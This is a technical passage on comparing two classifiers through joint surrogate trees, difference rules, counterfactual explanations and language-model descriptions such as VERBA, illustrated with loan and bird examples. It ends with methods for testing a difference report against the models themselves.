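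With ten pairs of models per dataset, joint trees beat direct trees in 62 of 90 comparisons, and this time the difference was significant. However, many of the pairs share a model, so they aren't independent, and Haldar and colleagues caution that the p-values may be overstated. Direct trees mostly did better when the models disagreed about more than half of all cases, and joint trees when disagreement was rarer.

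Accuracy is therefore only a modest reason to prefer a joint tree to a direct one. A better reason is the joint tree's link to the models' own logic. For two decision trees that classify mushrooms, having no odour is the most important feature in both models and in the joint tree, but it isn't among the direct tree's top five. This omission is reasonable, since a feature that both models use in the same way doesn't help predict disagreement. But someone who already knows the models would probably find the joint tree easier to follow.

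Grounded rule sets did poorly in this benchmark, but the results may not represent the method fairly. In 10 of 18 comparisons, their recall was 1.00 and their precision was about equal to the disagreement rate wherever that rate is given, so they must have marked nearly every case as a disagreement. For the first HELOC pair, this gave them the highest F1 of any method (0.37), although marking every case doesn't show a reader where the models differ. By the earlier bound on surrogate errors, the two surrogates for this pair can disagree about every case only if their error rates add up to at least 77%. The error rates in Nair and colleagues' own Adult example add up to 25%, so something probably went wrong with the surrogates or with how the benchmark used them.

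Haldar and colleagues also repeated the changed-label test, on eight datasets, and found that joint trees recovered the changed rule more often than separate surrogates did. They explain that separate surrogates tend to cut the changed region into many small pieces, none of which resembles the original rule. But their standard was lenient. They counted a rule as recovered at a similarity of 0.3, which two rules that each cover 100 records reach if they share 47 of them.

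### When a short list misses most of the difference

HELOC is a dataset of about 10,000 applications for home equity credit. The joint trees gave 15 or 16 rules for it, which a loan officer could easily read, but their recall was only 0.06 for one pair of models and 0.13 for the other. The first pair disagrees on 170 of every 1,000 applicants. The rules mark about 40 of those 1,000, and the models disagree on only 10 of the 40. The rules miss the other 160, so someone who relied on them would think the models far more alike than they are.

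The surrogates are too inaccurate for this comparison. Their errors are about 7% for the boosted trees and 20% for the forest, which together exceed the 17% of cases on which the models disagree. Separate surrogates have almost the same errors and also miss about four fifths of the disagreements, even with 234 rules, so the short list is only part of the problem.

The disagreements may also be hard to describe in any form. Haldar and colleagues trained boosted trees, which are far more flexible than a single readable tree, to predict the disagreements directly. The boosted trees' F1 scores were only 0.14 and 0.05.

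Two models can also be compared without surrogates. Doda and colleagues did this by giving the two classifiers' outputs to a language model. Malladi, Menon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs in Natural Language through Sample Learning* that joint surrogates often need access to training data. Their method generates artificial inputs that show where two models agree and disagree, and a language model then describes the pattern. They report explanations 18% to 24% more faithful than those of the strongest existing methods, on both text and tabular data.

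### Checking a model after bias mitigation

Haldar and colleagues also used a joint tree to check an attempt to make a model fairer. The model predicts who will respond to an advertisement, and the data are synthetic but based on a real campaign. A search for bias found that the model predicted far too many responses from people who don't own their homes. It gave homeowners positive predictions at 0.48 times the rate of non-homeowners.

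To correct this, Haldar and colleagues changed the model's least certain decisions in favour of homeowners and against non-homeowners. The ratio rose from 0.48 to 1.1, and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) fell only from 0.572 to 0.568, so by these measures the correction worked. A model that guesses at random would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

The joint tree for the models before and after the correction first separates homeowners from non-homeowners. Among non-homeowners outside the ages of 25 to 34, it shows groups for whom only the corrected model predicts a response. The original model already predicted too many responses from non-homeowners, so the correction seems to have made the problem worse for these groups.

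An overall ratio can't reveal this kind of side effect, but the finding is odd because a correction that only turns uncertain decisions against non-homeowners should never add a positive prediction for one of them. The increase may have occurred because the procedure also moved the model's general cut-off for a positive prediction, or the difference may be an error of the surrogates. Running both models on the non-homeowners in these groups would show which explanation is correct.

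## How a global difference compares with a counterfactual about one case

Difference rules describe groups of people, but someone who loses a loan when the bank switches models may want to know why the new model declined her in particular and what she could change to be approved. Local explanations answer these two questions and are closely related to difference rules.

### What guarantees a decision and what would reverse it

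*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of local explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values can be changed to reverse the decision while all the others stay fixed. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that they contain no superfluous features, but one minimal set can be larger than another.

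Ignatiev and colleagues use the example of a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. It predicts "reads" if the item is short and either starts a new thread or has a known author. For a short item by a known author in a new thread, they give "short and in a new thread" as the only abductive explanation. But "short and by a known author" is also one, because the tree predicts "reads" for such items in both new and old threads.

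The contrastive explanations reveal the omission. Making the item long reverses the prediction. Moving it to an old thread and making the author unknown also reverses it, but neither change is enough alone. Every abductive explanation must share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, the contrastive changes could reverse the prediction without altering any of the values that supposedly guarantee it. The minimal sets that meet this requirement are "length and thread" and "length and author", and the second is the missing explanation.

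A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The proof uses Raymond Reiter's 1980s result on diagnosing faulty systems. Software for repairing contradictory formulas can therefore find contrastive explanations. The applicant's details contradict the requirement that the decision be the opposite one, so the software looks for a minimal set of details to drop. *A Symbolic Approach for Counterfactual Explanations* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2020) uses this method and tries it on Bayesian classifiers.

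According to the definition Seveso quotes, a counterfactual explanation is a changed input that gets a different decision and differs as little as possible from the original. Many authors treat "contrastive" and "counterfactual" as synonyms, although Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, warns that the two may differ. Naming a yes/no feature to change also gives its new value, but for a numeric feature, "change the income" is less informative than "raise the income to 50,001". To say which change is smallest, one must also decide how many dollars of income count as much as a year of age.

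### One applicant and five questions

Suppose a loan applicant is salaried and an existing customer but has neither a guarantor nor savings. Model A = a ∧ (b ∨ c) approves her, and model B = ¬b ∧ (c ∨ d) declines her.

B's refusal has two abductive explanations. One is that she is a customer, and the other is that she has neither a guarantor nor savings. Either alone is enough for a refusal, so B's counterfactual has to undo both. To get a loan, she would have to stop being a customer and get either a guarantor or savings.

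Audemard and colleagues show a quick way to find all the contrastive explanations for a tree's decision. For each path that leads to the opposite decision, one lists the conditions the applicant fails, then discards any list that contains another. Suppose model B's tree tests b, then c, then d. Its two approving paths are "not a customer, has a guarantor" and "not a customer, no guarantor, has savings". She fails both conditions on the first path and two of the three on the second, which gives the same two pairs of changes.

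Comparing two models raises further questions about the same applicant. For each question, the table gives the smallest changes that answer it and what the models would then decide.

| Question | Smallest change | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would reverse A's decision? | Lose her salary, or stop being a customer | Declines | Declines |
| What would reverse B's decision? | Stop being a customer and get a guarantor | Approves | Approves |
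| | Stop being a customer and get savings | Declines | Approves |
| What would reverse both decisions? | Stop being a customer and get savings | Declines | Approves |
| What would make the models agree? | Lose her salary, or stop being a customer | Declines | Declines |
| What would make both approve? | Stop being a customer and get a guarantor | Approves | Approves |

Ceasing to be a customer is part of an answer to every question, but its effect depends on what else changes. If nothing else changes, the models agree, but only because A now declines her too. If she also has a guarantor, both models approve her, and if she has savings instead, only B does. A report that offers "the counterfactual" without stating which question it answers could therefore lead her to make the wrong changes.

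The global statement is that only model A approves salaried existing customers. From this she can learn which group she belongs to and that the whole group loses its loans in the switch of models, but not how to get a loan. If she read it as advice and left the bank, both models would decline her.

The global difference rule also answers a local question about which facts about the applicant guarantee that A approves and B declines. The minimal set of such facts, called an abductive explanation, is "salaried and an existing customer", which is also the difference rule for the region where only A approves. Marques-Silva calls such explanations "localized" because one computes them for a single input, but they hold for every input that fits them. An abductive explanation of a disagreement is therefore always a correct difference rule.

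A rule derived from one applicant does not always cover a whole region. For a non-customer with a guarantor but no salary or savings, the rule is "no salary, not a customer, has a guarantor", which leaves out half of the B-only region. Finding the rule for the rest requires a second applicant, such as a salaried non-customer with savings and no guarantor.

### The two counterfactual problems

Geibinger and colleagues define two problems about single cases alongside their global problem. The answer again consists of three formulas: θ for the actual case, θ′ for an imagined alternative, and χ for what the two share. The formula θ ∧ χ must be true of the case and imply A ∧ ¬B, while θ′ ∧ χ must be true of at least one input and imply ¬A ∧ B. As in the global problem, the total size of the formulas must be as small as possible, and ties are broken in favor of a larger χ.

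The two problems differ in how much of the case θ ∧ χ must describe:

- In the counterfactual difference problem, it must describe the case completely.
- In the counterfactual contrastive problem, it only has to give a sufficient reason for the decisions.

Their example has one classifier for pelicans and one for seagulls. The first accepts any bird with a pouch under its beak. The second accepts small birds without a pouch that have either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The bird in question isn't small and has no grey wing. It has a white body, webbed feet and a pouch, so it counts as a pelican.

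| Problem | θ | θ′ | χ | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | Pouch | Small | (No pouch or not small), white body, webbed feet, no grey wing | 7 |
| Contrastive | Pouch | No pouch, small, grey wing | true | 4 |

In the first answer, the imagined seagull differs from the real bird in being small and having no pouch. In the second, it also has a grey wing. This changes the bird more but gives a shorter reason for calling something a seagull, since "grey wing" replaces "white body and webbed feet". The goal is a short reason in the contrastive problem and a small change in the difference problem.

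The clause "no pouch or not small" in the first answer comes from the tie-break. It would be more natural to put "pouch, not small" in θ and "no pouch, small" in θ′. That also takes seven letters, but it leaves three in χ instead of five.

The difference problem is directly linked to contrastive explanations. If the case is described in full, each unchanged feature must appear at least once in the answer and each changed feature at least twice, once for each value. The total is therefore the number of features plus the number of changes (5 + 2 = 7 for the bird), so the shortest answer has the fewest changes. If B is the negation of A, these changes are a smallest contrastive explanation of A's decision.

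For the loan applicant, the total is 4 + 2 = 6, and the two changes are to stop being a customer and to get savings. Together they reverse both decisions. Reversing both makes sense for birds, because a bird can't be both a pelican and a seagull, but it is odd for the applicant. She wants B to approve her and has no reason to want A to decline her, yet requiring A to decline her rules out the guarantor.

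The contrastive problem can be even less helpful. In one of its shortest answers for her, she keeps her salary and has savings but no account with the bank. Another, equally short and with an equally large χ, describes a non-customer with a guarantor and no salary. These answers are fine as a comparison of reasons, but not as advice for her.

Geibinger and colleagues also ran both problems on one randomly chosen case from each of their three datasets, so we can compare the lengths of the local and global answers.

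| Dataset | Counterfactual contrastive | Counterfactual difference | Global contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Wine | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Glass | 5 | 9 | 16 |

The iris is a versicolor with petals between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long and at most 1.65 cm wide. According to the class formulas, it would have been a virginica if its petals had been wider. The published text has "longer" instead of "wider", which must be a slip, because longer petals alone would leave the flower a versicolor.

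### Changes that work under both models

Someone whom the bank declines may spend months acting on a counterfactual, and the bank may retrain its model in the meantime. Suppose a salaried non-customer has neither a guarantor nor savings, and both models decline her. Model A would approve her if she became a customer or found a guarantor. Model B would approve her if she found a guarantor or built up savings, so only finding a guarantor works under both models. If she opens an account and the bank then switches to B, she will be in the same position as the salaried customer in the earlier example, whom B declines.

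*ReasonX* describes a tool that can search for changes of this kind. The tool represents the actual input and the changed input as two sets of numeric variables, and combines the conditions on these variables with the conditions along the paths of the two trees. The user can add constraints, for example that age must not decrease. In the query for two trees, both trees must put the actual input in one class and the changed input in the other.

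The published example has two trees with one test each. The first puts an input in class 0 if x₁ + x₂ < 5, and the second if x₁ + x₂ < 6. Both trees put the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 2 in class 0. The user requires x₁ to stay at 2. To reach class 1, x₂ must be at least 3 in the first tree and at least 4 in the second, so a change works in both only if x₂ ≥ 4. Values of at least 3 but less than 4 work only in the first tree.

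These values are also a small part of the global difference. The two trees disagree wherever x₁ + x₂ is at least 5 but less than 6, which is an infinitely long strip, and the query finds only the part where x₁ = 2. A query in the same language could express the whole strip by leaving both features open and asking for an input that the first tree puts in class 1 and the second in class 0. For ordinary trees, this amounts to intersecting their leaves.

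A more realistic test used two trees, each trained on one half of the Adult dataset, as if the second were a retrained version of the first. Both predict that a 61-year-old man earns at most $50,000. The search kept his race, sex and type of employer fixed, and didn't allow his age or education to fall. The smallest change that reversed the prediction was a capital gain of 5,095.51 in the first tree and 5,119.01 in the second. A gain between these two figures would have been enough before retraining but not afterwards.

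The smallest change is fragile because it stops just past a threshold, and a slight rise in that threshold undoes it. Requiring a change to hold in both trees avoids this problem only if the second tree already exists, and *ReasonX* offers no guarantee about future models.

### Looking up one case in a global difference

An exact list of difference rules can answer some local questions without any new search. Checking an applicant's details against each rule shows whether the models disagree about her. To find the smallest change that would reverse both decisions, one counts the conditions she fails in each rule for the opposite region. The salaried customer with no guarantor or savings would need three changes to satisfy "no salary, not a customer, has a guarantor" and two to satisfy "not a customer, no guarantor, has savings". This applies the path method for trees to the region instead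 of to one model. For numeric features, one measures how far each value lies from the interval in the rule.

However, the difference rules include only one of the two smallest changes that would get her a loan from model B. The other is to become a salaried non-customer with a guarantor. Both models approve such applicants, so no difference rule covers them. Finding every way to get a loan from B requires B's own class formula.

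Approximate rules are less safe to use in this way. The joint trees' rules for the HELOC data missed most of the disagreements, so anyone who looked up one of the missed cases would have wrongly concluded that the models agreed. Running both models on a single applicant is easier and gives an exact answer for any kind of model.

### Why many counterfactuals can miss a difference

An auditor can fail to piece together the global difference from counterfactuals for individual applicants, however many she collects. In the earlier income example, the two models disagree in three regions.

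Suppose the auditor looks at a thousand declined applicants with incomes of at most 40 and debts of at most 10. For each of them, the smallest change that would get a loan is raising the income above 40 under A and above 50 under B. The first applicant shows her that only A approves incomes over 40 and up to 50 with debts this low, and the other 999 add nothing. None of them leads her to the people with incomes over 80 and debts over 15, who lose their loans, or to those whose incomes are over 50 and up to 80 and whose debts are over 10 and up to 15, who gain one.

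A random sample of all applicants would do better, but it can still miss small regions. If a region contains 1% of applicants, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 randomly chosen applicants is in it. Discrepancy intervals can also miss regions, because they describe disagreement only near the cases one starts from. The auditor also can't tell when to stop, because finding nothing new doesn't show that no regions remain. Intersecting the leaves of two trees checks every pair of leaves, so the auditor knows that no regions remain once it is finished.

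For a single tree, one can list every counterfactual for one person, but the list may be long. Audemard and colleagues trained trees on 90 datasets without limiting their depth. On data about reoffending, the trees had about 13,800 nodes on average, and a typical case had 54 contrastive explanations and about 10,000 abductive ones. A typical contrastive explanation involved only three conditions, compared with 14 for a typical abductive explanation. A person who receives one short counterfactual may therefore be seeing only a small part of her options.

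### When the local explanation is the better one

A counterfactual is usually more useful to the person affected than a list of regions where the two models differ, because it starts from her circumstances and leaves out everything that doesn't bear on them.

However, *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) warns that an explanation may not address the alternative people have in mind. This can easily happen after an update. If our applicant asks why the bank declined her, she may mean "instead of approving me" or "when the old model would have approved me". B's counterfactual answers the first question. For the second, she needs to know that the bank has changed its model and that the new one declines existing customers. The difference rule tells her this, so it is useful to her too.

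Counterfactuals can also account for what a person is able to change. A difference rule treats "over 45" and "has savings" alike, although people can't choose their age. With *ReasonX*, a user can fix some features and allow others to change in only one direction. These constraints depend on the person and her situation, so they don't naturally fit in a description of two models.

Local explanations are also often more accurate when the models need surrogates. *ReasonX* compared trees that imitate a model everywhere with trees that imitate it only near the case being explained, all at most three levels deep. The local trees had higher fidelity on four of five datasets. On South German Credit, for example, their fidelity was 0.952, compared with 0.767 for the global trees. The comparison somewhat favors the local trees, because the artificial cases near the applicant varied only in their continuous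 features. On the same dataset, the local trees also gave no contrastive rule for 35% of cases, apparently because the artificial cases often all got the same decision. But when a counterfactual specifies a complete input, anyone with access to the original model can test it by running the model once.

Auditors can also use single cases, since one applicant who loses her loan is enough to refute the claim that an update harms nobody. *Declarative Reasoning on Explanations Using Constraint Logic Programming* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2023) illustrates another use with an imagined conversation between its tool and a 35-year-old who was refused credit. The tool offers two ways to reverse the decision, paying off a car lease or being ten years older. The applicant finds the second option strange, asks about people with the same profile who are 35 or younger, and learns that the model always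 rejects them. A further question shows that an age over 35 would be enough. This doesn't fit the earlier answer of ten years, but the exchange still gives grounds to suspect age bias.

In the second question, the applicant leaves the age open within a range, which turns a counterfactual about one person into a statement about a small group. Leaving more features open would make the group larger. An auditor can go from a suspicious case to a region in this way. She would have to put the same question to the old model to find out whether an update introduced the bias, and she would need the global difference to find out whether the update created other biases like it.

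## Wording the difference and testing it before use

Auditors and loan officers will mostly read a global difference as sentences, not formulas. *Update Opacity* (2026) points out that after an update, their idea of how the system works may still fit the old version. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers "update cards" that would list new performance figures, shifts in the training data and changed limitations for users. But these cards describe the model in general and don't explain how the reasoning of two versions differs. A short list of difference rules could explain this, if people understand the list and it is true of the models.

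### From rules to sentences

In the loan example, the decision diagram for the B-only region has three paths, and printing one sentence per path would repeat "not a customer" three times. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 100 people in which longer explanations and repeated variables slowed readers down and left them less satisfied. It therefore helps to merge paths first and then group what they share. Two of the paths cover people with savings but no guarantor and differ only in salary, so they merge into one. Both remaining rules apply to non-customers, which gives:

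Model B approves these non-customers, and model A declines them:

- those with a guarantor but no salary
- those with savings but no guarantor

This takes five conditions instead of eleven. The list format also avoids a common ambiguity in sentences that mix "and" with "or". For example, "Model A approves applicants who are salaried and existing customers or have a guarantor" could mean that every approved applicant must be salaried, which is correct and covers six of the sixteen kinds of applicant. It could also mean that a guarantor is enough without a salary, which would cover ten.

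Each statement should name both models and both decisions. "Added rule" is a poor substitute, because a rule added to the class "approve" gives people loans while one added to the class "decline" takes them away. Coverage needs two numbers, the cases that match the rule and the cases among them on which the models really disagree. A template could be:

Model [A or B] approves applicants who [conditions], and model [B or A] declines them. Of [total] recent applications, [number] meet these conditions, and model [A or B] approved [number] of those that model [B or A] declined.

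### ContrXT's text generator

ContrXT writes its sentences with a module called BDD2Text. Seveso describes the module using six standard tasks in generating text from data: choosing the content, ordering it, combining sentences, choosing words, referring to things clearly and applying grammar. The decision diagrams already determine the content and its order, so BDD2Text only has to do the other four tasks.

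BDD2Text reads the paths from the diagrams and applies frequent itemset mining, a technique best known for finding products that shoppers often buy together. Each path is a basket and each condition is an item. "Not a customer" appears in all three loan paths, and "not a customer, no guarantor, has savings" appears in two. BDD2Text states such shared conditions once and inserts the results into preset sentences, with separate parts for added and deleted paths. Colours show which features must be present and which must be absent.

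Grouping alone doesn't merge paths, so it could produce "non-customers with savings and no guarantor, whether salaried or not", which is correct but longer than necessary. Negations marked by colour should also include the word "not", since the colour disappears when someone pastes the text into a plain email.

### What fifteen readers understood

Malandri and colleagues tested the sentences on 15 people recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for research. (The thesis seems to put the number at 152, but the 2 is a footnote mark.) Participants read four explanations of changes in the newsgroup classifiers, and picked the statements that followed from each. For the atheism topic, Seveso gives three of the options:

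- Lacking both "atheists" and "political_atheists" is by itself a rule in both versions.
- Together with other criteria, "keith" can indicate both added and deleted paths.
- Having "bill" but neither "atheists" nor "political_atheists" counted in the new version but not in the old one.

Only the statement about "bill" is right. Participants averaged 89% accuracy and an F1 score of 87%. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.7. Malandri and colleagues call this acceptable, though by Krippendorff's usual standard it supports only tentative conclusions.

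The F1 score is more convincing than the accuracy. If the other questions also had one right statement in three, and accuracy counted each statement separately, someone who ticked nothing would be 67% accurate but have an F1 of 0. Judging by the F1 score, most participants could read the format, including its negations and the direction of the change.

The study doesn't show that the text is true of the models. The surrogates were imperfect copies of the two BERT models, and ContrXT drops variables that can matter, so a participant could have earned full marks for a statement that is false of BERT. Participants also didn't have to decide whether to deploy the new classifier, and no comparison group saw a different format, such as the bare rules.

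### Whether seeing a difference improves decisions

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested people's decisions about whether to keep an updated game-playing agent. Participants corrected an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each round of corrections, the system proposed a new version, which could be better or worse. Three groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where they had just corrected the agent, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. A control group received only a notice, and the update went ahead automatically.

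The analysis covers 280 people. When the new version was worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the board with the biggest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. But the two groups were about equally satisfied with their explanations (4.90 and 4.98 on a seven-point scale), and the second group gave higher ratings for how well the explanations showed the effect of their feedback. User ratings of a difference report therefore can't replace testing what people do with it.

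The result supports showing people where two versions differ, but participants watched demonstrations, so it isn't evidence for using rules to explain the difference. Solomon and colleagues also used the true scoring system to pick the most revealing board. A lender comparing two models usually can't do the equivalent, because it doesn't yet know who will repay.

*Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (Panavas, Crnovrsanin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to A-only and B-only regions. Its tool, SetMLVis, groups the objects that several models detect in images by which models found them. Eight computer science students did five comparison tasks with SetMLVis and with FiftyOne, an established tool without this grouping. With SetMLVis, all eight found a pattern in one model's false detections, and three could tell which two models shared the most detections.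 With FiftyOne, only four found the pattern, and none could tell which two models shared the most detections.

In nine cases across all tasks, a student succeeded with only one of the tools, and it was SetMLVis every time (p = 0.004). This is encouraging, but the nine cases come from at most eight people and mostly from two tasks. Panavas and colleagues acknowledge that they needed more participants and that the power analysis behind their sample size was wrong.

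A better study of difference rules would give people new cases and ask which model approves each one. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) tested people this way on single algorithms. Participants whose idea of the algorithm fully matched its real objective predicted 97.5% of its behaviour correctly, so people with the right idea rarely misapplied it. But 8% of participants had a largely wrong idea and were still right at least 80% of the time. A difference report should therefore be tested with some cases near the edges of the rules, where a rough guess fails.

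Asking people to choose between models is harder to do fairly. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants had to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers from their explanations alone, because all three gave the same answers on the images shown. The researchers had selected images for which the more accurate classifiers also had the more reasonable explanations. Success therefore shows that a participant understood the explanations, but not that people can usually identify the better model from explanations.

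### VERBA: a language model as writer and reader

VERBA, the language-model method described earlier, replaces both the preset sentences and the human readers. Doda and colleagues made pairs of similar models by adding random noise to a model's coefficients, thresholds or weights until the original and the altered version disagreed on a chosen share of cases. The two models' accuracies stayed within five percentage points of each other. They did this for logistic regressions, decision trees and small neural networks, on data about blood donors, diabetes and car ratings.

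The writer was one of four language models from 2024. It was instructed to give numerical ranges and avoid vague words such as "high" and "low". The reader was always Llama 3.3, which had to predict one model's outputs from the description and the other model's outputs. The scores average both directions of prediction.

The table shows results for GPT-4o's descriptions of decision trees chosen to disagree on 20% to 25% of cases. The first figure in each cell is for descriptions based on outputs alone, and the second is for those based on outputs and the text of both trees.

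| Data | All cases | Cases where the trees disagree | Cases where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors | 0.77, 0.88 | 0.63, 0.73 | 0.81, 0.92 |
| Diabetes | 0.82, 0.91 | 0.54, 0.77 | 0.95, 0.98 |
| Car ratings | 0.73, 0.85 | 0.52, 0.70 | 0.79, 0.89 |

Without the trees, the descriptions for blood donors and cars do no better overall than copying the known outputs, which would score 0.75 to 0.80. The diabetes result is better than it looks. Judging from the three scores together, the trees disagreed on about 32% of the test cases, so copying would have scored only 0.68. The reader found 54% of the disagreements, and about 84% of the disagreements it predicted were real.

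All these figures come from small samples. The reader had fewer than 80 cases from each dataset, so there were only 15 to 20 disagreements to find between a typical pair of models.

The test can also miss a description that gets the direction of the difference wrong. With two classes, a reader who knows one model's output and knows that the models disagree can infer the other output, so such a description can still score well. In excerpts that Doda and colleagues print, two descriptions of the same pair of logistic regressions for blood donors disagree about direction. For overlapping ranges of all four features, the first model predicts a donation and the second does not in Claude's text, while the second is more likely to predict one in GPT-4o's. Hiding both models' outputs and asking the reader to predict both would expose such errors.

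In the same excerpts, the disagreement concerns donors whose last donation was between about −90 and −65 months ago. The data had been rescaled before the language models saw them, so a person can't interpret these ranges. A language model can evidently use a description that a blood bank couldn't, so VERBA's scores are little evidence of how well people could use its descriptions.

In another experiment, the two models learned from different data, because Doda and colleagues had reversed the sign of a quarter of the values for one feature. Gemini's descriptions of the logistic regressions let the reader get 96% of the disagreements right but only 70% of the agreements, so they probably made the difference sound too broad. (GPT-4o's scores in this experiment can't be right, since its overall 0.70 is below both its 0.82 on disagreements and its 0.75 on agreements.)

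### A report that needs checking

Whatever wrote the sentences, someone can check them against the models. Take the two lenders' models from the income example, with incomes spread evenly from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 20. Suppose a report on them contains two rules:

- **Income over 80, debt over 10:** only A approves.
- **Income over 50 up to 80, debt over 10 up to 15:** only B approves.

The rule for high incomes is too broad, and the report omits every applicant whose income is over 40 but no more than 50 and whose debt is at most 10. Checking only the total would miss both errors, because the rules cover 10% and 7.5% of applicants, and the sum of 17.5% is exactly the share on which the models disagree.

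### Run both models inside each rule

The most direct test is to run both original models, not their surrogates, on cases that match each rule, and count how many only A approves, only B approves, both approve and neither approves. Inside the rule for high incomes, only A approves half of the applicants and both models approve the other half, those with debts of at most 15. The pattern of errors points to a cause:

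| Result inside the rule | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The models agree on some of the cases | The rule is too broad, perhaps because of a large minimum leaf size or a dropped variable |
| The models agree on nearly all of them | A surrogate is wrong there |
| Only the other model approves | Someone swapped the models or the class labels |
| Only A approves some cases and only B approves others | The method looked for disagreement without separating the directions |

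The rule should be tested on new cases, because a rule that fits chance patterns will look accurate on the records that produced it. If few real records meet the rule's conditions, one can generate artificial cases that do, leaving out impossible combinations. If the rule is correct for all of 300 random cases, its error rate is probably below 1%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of cases.

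It is best to test a rule by running the whole deployed system. *Update Opacity* lists recalibration, revised features and updated software dependencies among the changes that can affect outputs. If a rule fits the trained model but fails in the deployed system, one of these changes is a likely reason.

### Measure disagreement outside all the rules

A report can pass the test on cases that match its rules and still leave out most of the difference. Sampling cases that match no rule and running both models on them shows how much is missing. In the example, 82.5% of applicants match no rule, and the models disagree on about 6% of these, or about 5% of all applicants. The report therefore covers 12.5 of the 17.5 percentage points of disagreement, a recall of 71%.

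Finding no disagreement outside the rules is reassuring only if the sample is large enough, and a smaller update needs a larger sample. With no disagreements in 1,000 cases, the true rate outside the rules could still be 0.3%. That hardly matters if the update changes 17.5% of decisions, but if it changes 1%, the report could be missing almost a third of the changes.

If disagreements turn up outside the rules, one can fit a small tree to the cases there. A clear new region, such as incomes above 40 and up to 50 with low debts, suggests that the original method was too coarse, perhaps because of a depth limit or wide quantiles. If the tree finds no clear region, the remaining disagreements are probably scattered, and the report should state the rules' recall so that readers don't assume the rules are complete.

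### Weight the regions by people and by volume

The correct part of the high-income rule and the missing region each cover 5% of the volume, but they can contain very different numbers of applicants. If 20 of 10,000 recent applications fall in the first and 900 in the second, the report describes a difference that affects 0.2% of applicants and omits one that affects 9%.

A region with a large volume but almost no records may consist of impossible combinations of values, or of a group the lender hasn't served yet. The lender can ignore impossible combinations, but should keep a rule about an unserved group if it plans to expand. The records should be applications rather than existing accounts, because accounts leave out people the old model declined.

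The opposite problem, a tiny volume with many people in it, often comes from round numbers. An income of exactly 50 has no volume, but many applicants may report it. An applicant with this income and a debt of 5 gets a loan only from model A, because model B requires an income over 50. Writing "at least 50" instead of "over 50" in the report would give the wrong result for all such applicants.

### Repeat with new samples and seeds

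An exact comparison of two trees must give the same regions every time it is run, so any change means a bug. Surrogates, trees fitted to disagreements, and descriptions by language models can vary between runs, so it makes sense to produce the report perhaps ten times, with a new sample of records and a new random seed each time.

Runs should be compared by which applicants the rules cover rather than by how the rules are worded. If a rule tests different features in each run but covers nearly the same people, which can happen when features are correlated, any of the wordings will do for current applicants. If the rule covers different people each time, or appears in only three runs out of ten, there are probably too few records or too few real disagreements to support it. A language model that reverses the direction of the difference from one run to the next has failed outright.

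Retraining model B itself with a new seed tests whether the difference comes from the new data or from chance in training. If the difference changes, chance caused it, though the report may still be correct about the B that the lender plans to deploy. Repetition can't replace the test inside each rule, because a surrogate that is too shallow can make the same mistake every time.

### Compare a model with itself

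Comparing model A with itself should report no difference. Exact methods always pass this test, and so does a tree fitted to disagreements, since every label is "agree". The test is more useful for separately trained surrogates, but only if each surrogate gets its own sample and seed. With the same sample and seed, the two surrogates will be identical, so the test can't reveal false differences.

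Any rules that appear when A is compared with itself are false alarms, and their total coverage shows how much apparent difference the method produces on its own. If these rules cover 3% of cases, and the rules from comparing A with B cover 4%, most of the reported difference may be noise.

The test is especially useful when the two models come with different datasets, as in the newsgroup comparison. One would run the old BERT model on both the older and the newer posts and give ContrXT the two sets of predictions. If "bill" appeared as an added rule, the new posts alone would be enough to explain it. Seveso's comparison of two nearly identical naive Bayes models couldn't reveal this problem, because both models used the same data.

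One can test a language model's descriptions by giving it the same outputs twice, under the names "model 1" and "model 2". Any difference it then describes is false. VERBA's instructions are to find where the outputs diverge, which may encourage the language model to invent a difference.

A method that never reports a difference would also pass this test, so testers should also introduce a known change, as in the changed-label test, and check that the report includes it.
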